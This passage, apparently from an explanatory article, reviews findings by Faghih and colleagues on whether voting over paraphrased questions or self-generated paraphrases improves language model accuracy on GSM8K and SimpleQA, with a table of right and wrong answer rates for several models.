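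The results of Faghih and colleagues roughly follow this pattern. On GSM8K, where the models were usually right, the majority answer was more accurate than the average wording for all 13 models, by 2 to 5 points. On SimpleQA, where they were usually wrong, voting mostly made no difference or slightly lowered accuracy. With voting, GPT-4.1 gained 3.9 points over its average wording on GSM8K and 1.0 on SimpleQA.

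Voting was more accurate than asking the original question in only 8 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, and less accurate in 39. Some of the gain on GSM8K may also come from outvoting faulty paraphrases, which a user who asks only once would not have introduced. Benchmark questions are written with unusual care, though, so voting might help more with a hastily written question.

Voting over paraphrases also takes several times as much computation as answering once. A fair comparison would spend the same amount on repeated answers to a single wording, which already raised accuracy on AIME in the tests of long demonstrations. Without that comparison, the benefit of varying the wording is unknown.

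Faghih and colleagues also tried a cheaper remedy, in which the model writes several paraphrases of a question and then gives one answer with all of them in view. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more right answers. Most also gave more wrong ones:

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Share of attempts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
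| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |

GPT-3.5 and Qwen3-8B gave more right answers mainly because they declined to answer less often. GPT-4o became more cautious, giving fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. Only GPT-4.1's gain, of 2.4 points, looks like better recall. A prompt that merely encouraged guessing might have helped the other models as much.
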